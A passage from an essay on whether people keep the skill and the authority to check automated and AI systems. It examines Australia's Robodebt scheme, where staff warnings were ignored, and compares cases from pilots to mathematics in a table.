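People have always depended on specialists, and most airline passengers could not check an autopilot. People have also long worried about new tools. Kallel and El Louadi cite Plato's Socrates, who warned that writing would make people forgetful, and argue that the many failed predictions of mental decline should make us more sceptical of the next one. They accept that AI differs from writing or printing because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results. The earlier record is still somewhat reassuring because it shows that people often develop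 new skills that nobody predicted.

The arithmetic of the two experts supports relying on specialists, provided a field keeps training new ones and has enough to cover the work. The World Economic Forum piece says too few people understand what an AI model does and can explain it to elected bodies, and it calls for more. A country probably needs only hundreds or thousands of these specialists, so training them is much easier than keeping every office worker in practice. But they couldn't check millions of contracts and tax returns, and they wouldn't know the local details known to the people who handle those documents.

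AI also frees time that people could spend on checking. Kallel and El Louadi say that the idea of knowledge collapse would be wrong if people systematically used this time for harder work that added to public knowledge. AccComp and Meta mostly used the gains to produce more. METR, which used AI to analyse Anthropic's data, is a better example for the optimists, but its job was checking, so it had no other output to increase.

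Perhaps the most hopeful argument is that AI lets more people question experts. A tenant can ask a chatbot whether a clause in her lease is legal, and a patient can ask what else might explain a test result. In the hypothetical, that would be like adding thousands of weak checkers who each know one case very well. There seems to be no direct evidence that lay people with AI catch more of experts' mistakes. The tenant would also be a poor independent check on her landlord's lawyer if they both used the same model, because it might make the same mistake for both.

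### Robodebt: the staff who were right

These arguments all concern whether enough people can still tell when a system is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that it may matter more whether anyone listens to those people.

From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing recipients' reported income with annual pay data from the tax office, averaged over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her pay averages A$1,000 over each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as having hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits and bills her for a debt she doesn't owe. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves. Under the new system, according to The Canberra Times, recipients had to prove the debt wrong, often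 with evidence that was impossible to collect.

People inside the government noticed problems early. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about proposing the scheme without testing it (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned managers in 2016 and 2017 that the government was in effect stealing from vulnerable people. She retired in mid-2017, and the scheme continued. The Goulburn Post reported that the Royal Commission into the scheme later found she had been "absolutely correct" and that people of her calibre were not listened to. According to Macdonald, other staff said they felt silenced, and some left the public service.

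Expertise outside the department didn't stop the scheme either. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports the commissioner's finding that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also lists the bodies that failed to hinder the scheme, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the tribunal that hears appeals against welfare decisions. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), and the NACC (2026) made findings against two of them. The NACC examined the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, among other matters. According to SBS, a separate inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct. The inquiry also described leaders who were intimidating and staff who felt unable to raise risks.

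This strongly supports the view that authority can matter more than skill. Suppose a department acts on warnings about one problem in ten. Ten experts who each notice 70% of problems will together notice almost all of them, but the department will correct only about 10%. Hiring ten more experts would not raise that share, because the same managers would ignore their warnings too.

But Robodebt can't show that skill is unimportant. The error was simple, and some staff had recently done the work by hand. If the scheme had run for fifteen years, the department might have been full of people who had never compared a payslip with a benefit claim, with nobody like Taylor to object. Her warnings also eventually helped the Royal Commission establish what the department could have known.

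The remedies depend on both skill and authority. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that it consider creating a body to audit such systems. Publishing an algorithm achieves little if no outsider can tell that it is wrong, so these reforms would work less well in a country that had lost the relevant skills.

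### The cases side by side

The table compares Robodebt with the main cases from earlier sections. Researchers directly tested pilots and colonoscopy doctors without their usual automation, and ran smaller tests on programmers. For most of the other groups, the evidence about skill comes from interviews, output figures or what happened after something went wrong. In nearly every case somebody still had the knowledge, but often that somebody was a supplier, a few specialists or staff without the power to act on it.

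| Case | Practice lost | Unaided checking measured? | Training pipeline affected? | Substitute available | Who held the knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Weaving by hand | Only indirectly, through loom output | New weavers learned on the power looms | Devices that stopped the loom | Mill weavers |
| Machine tools | Choosing speeds and planning cuts | No | Little evidence | Gauges and inspection of parts | Programmers and planners, and machinists in some shops |
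| Airline pilots | Hand-flying and navigating without the computer | Yes, in simulators | Partly, as some never learned to hand-fly at high altitude | Automation, alarms and a second pilot | Pilots, though navigation and diagnosis were weak |
| AccComp's accountants | Fixed-asset calculations | No | Yes, for those who joined around the time the software arrived | Questions from the tax agency and clients | The software vendor and the head of the unit |
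| Support agents | Little, as they still wrote many replies | No, only chat times during outages | Unknown for agents who start with AI | Customers' reactions | The agents and the AI model |
| Colonoscopy | Some searching without AI | Yes, through detection rates, with mixed results | Unclear, as no trial had newcomers who never used AI | The software, for many polyps | The doctors |
| Software | Writing and reading code | Partly, in small experiments | Probably, though AI's share of the hiring fall is unknown | Tests, AI reviewers and quick reversals | Engineers for some parts, and possibly nobody for others |
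| Mathematics | Possibly, working through hard problems | No | Possibly, judging by one survey | Lean, for exactly stated theorems | A few specialists, and nobody yet for some proofs |
| Checks on AI companies | None shown | No | Partly, as students lack computing power | Inside access for evaluators, and downloadable models | The companies and a few evaluators |
| Robodebt | Checking income discrepancies case by case | No, but staff warnings proved correct | Not studied | A tribunal and an ombudsman, which did not stop it | Frontline staff with little authority |
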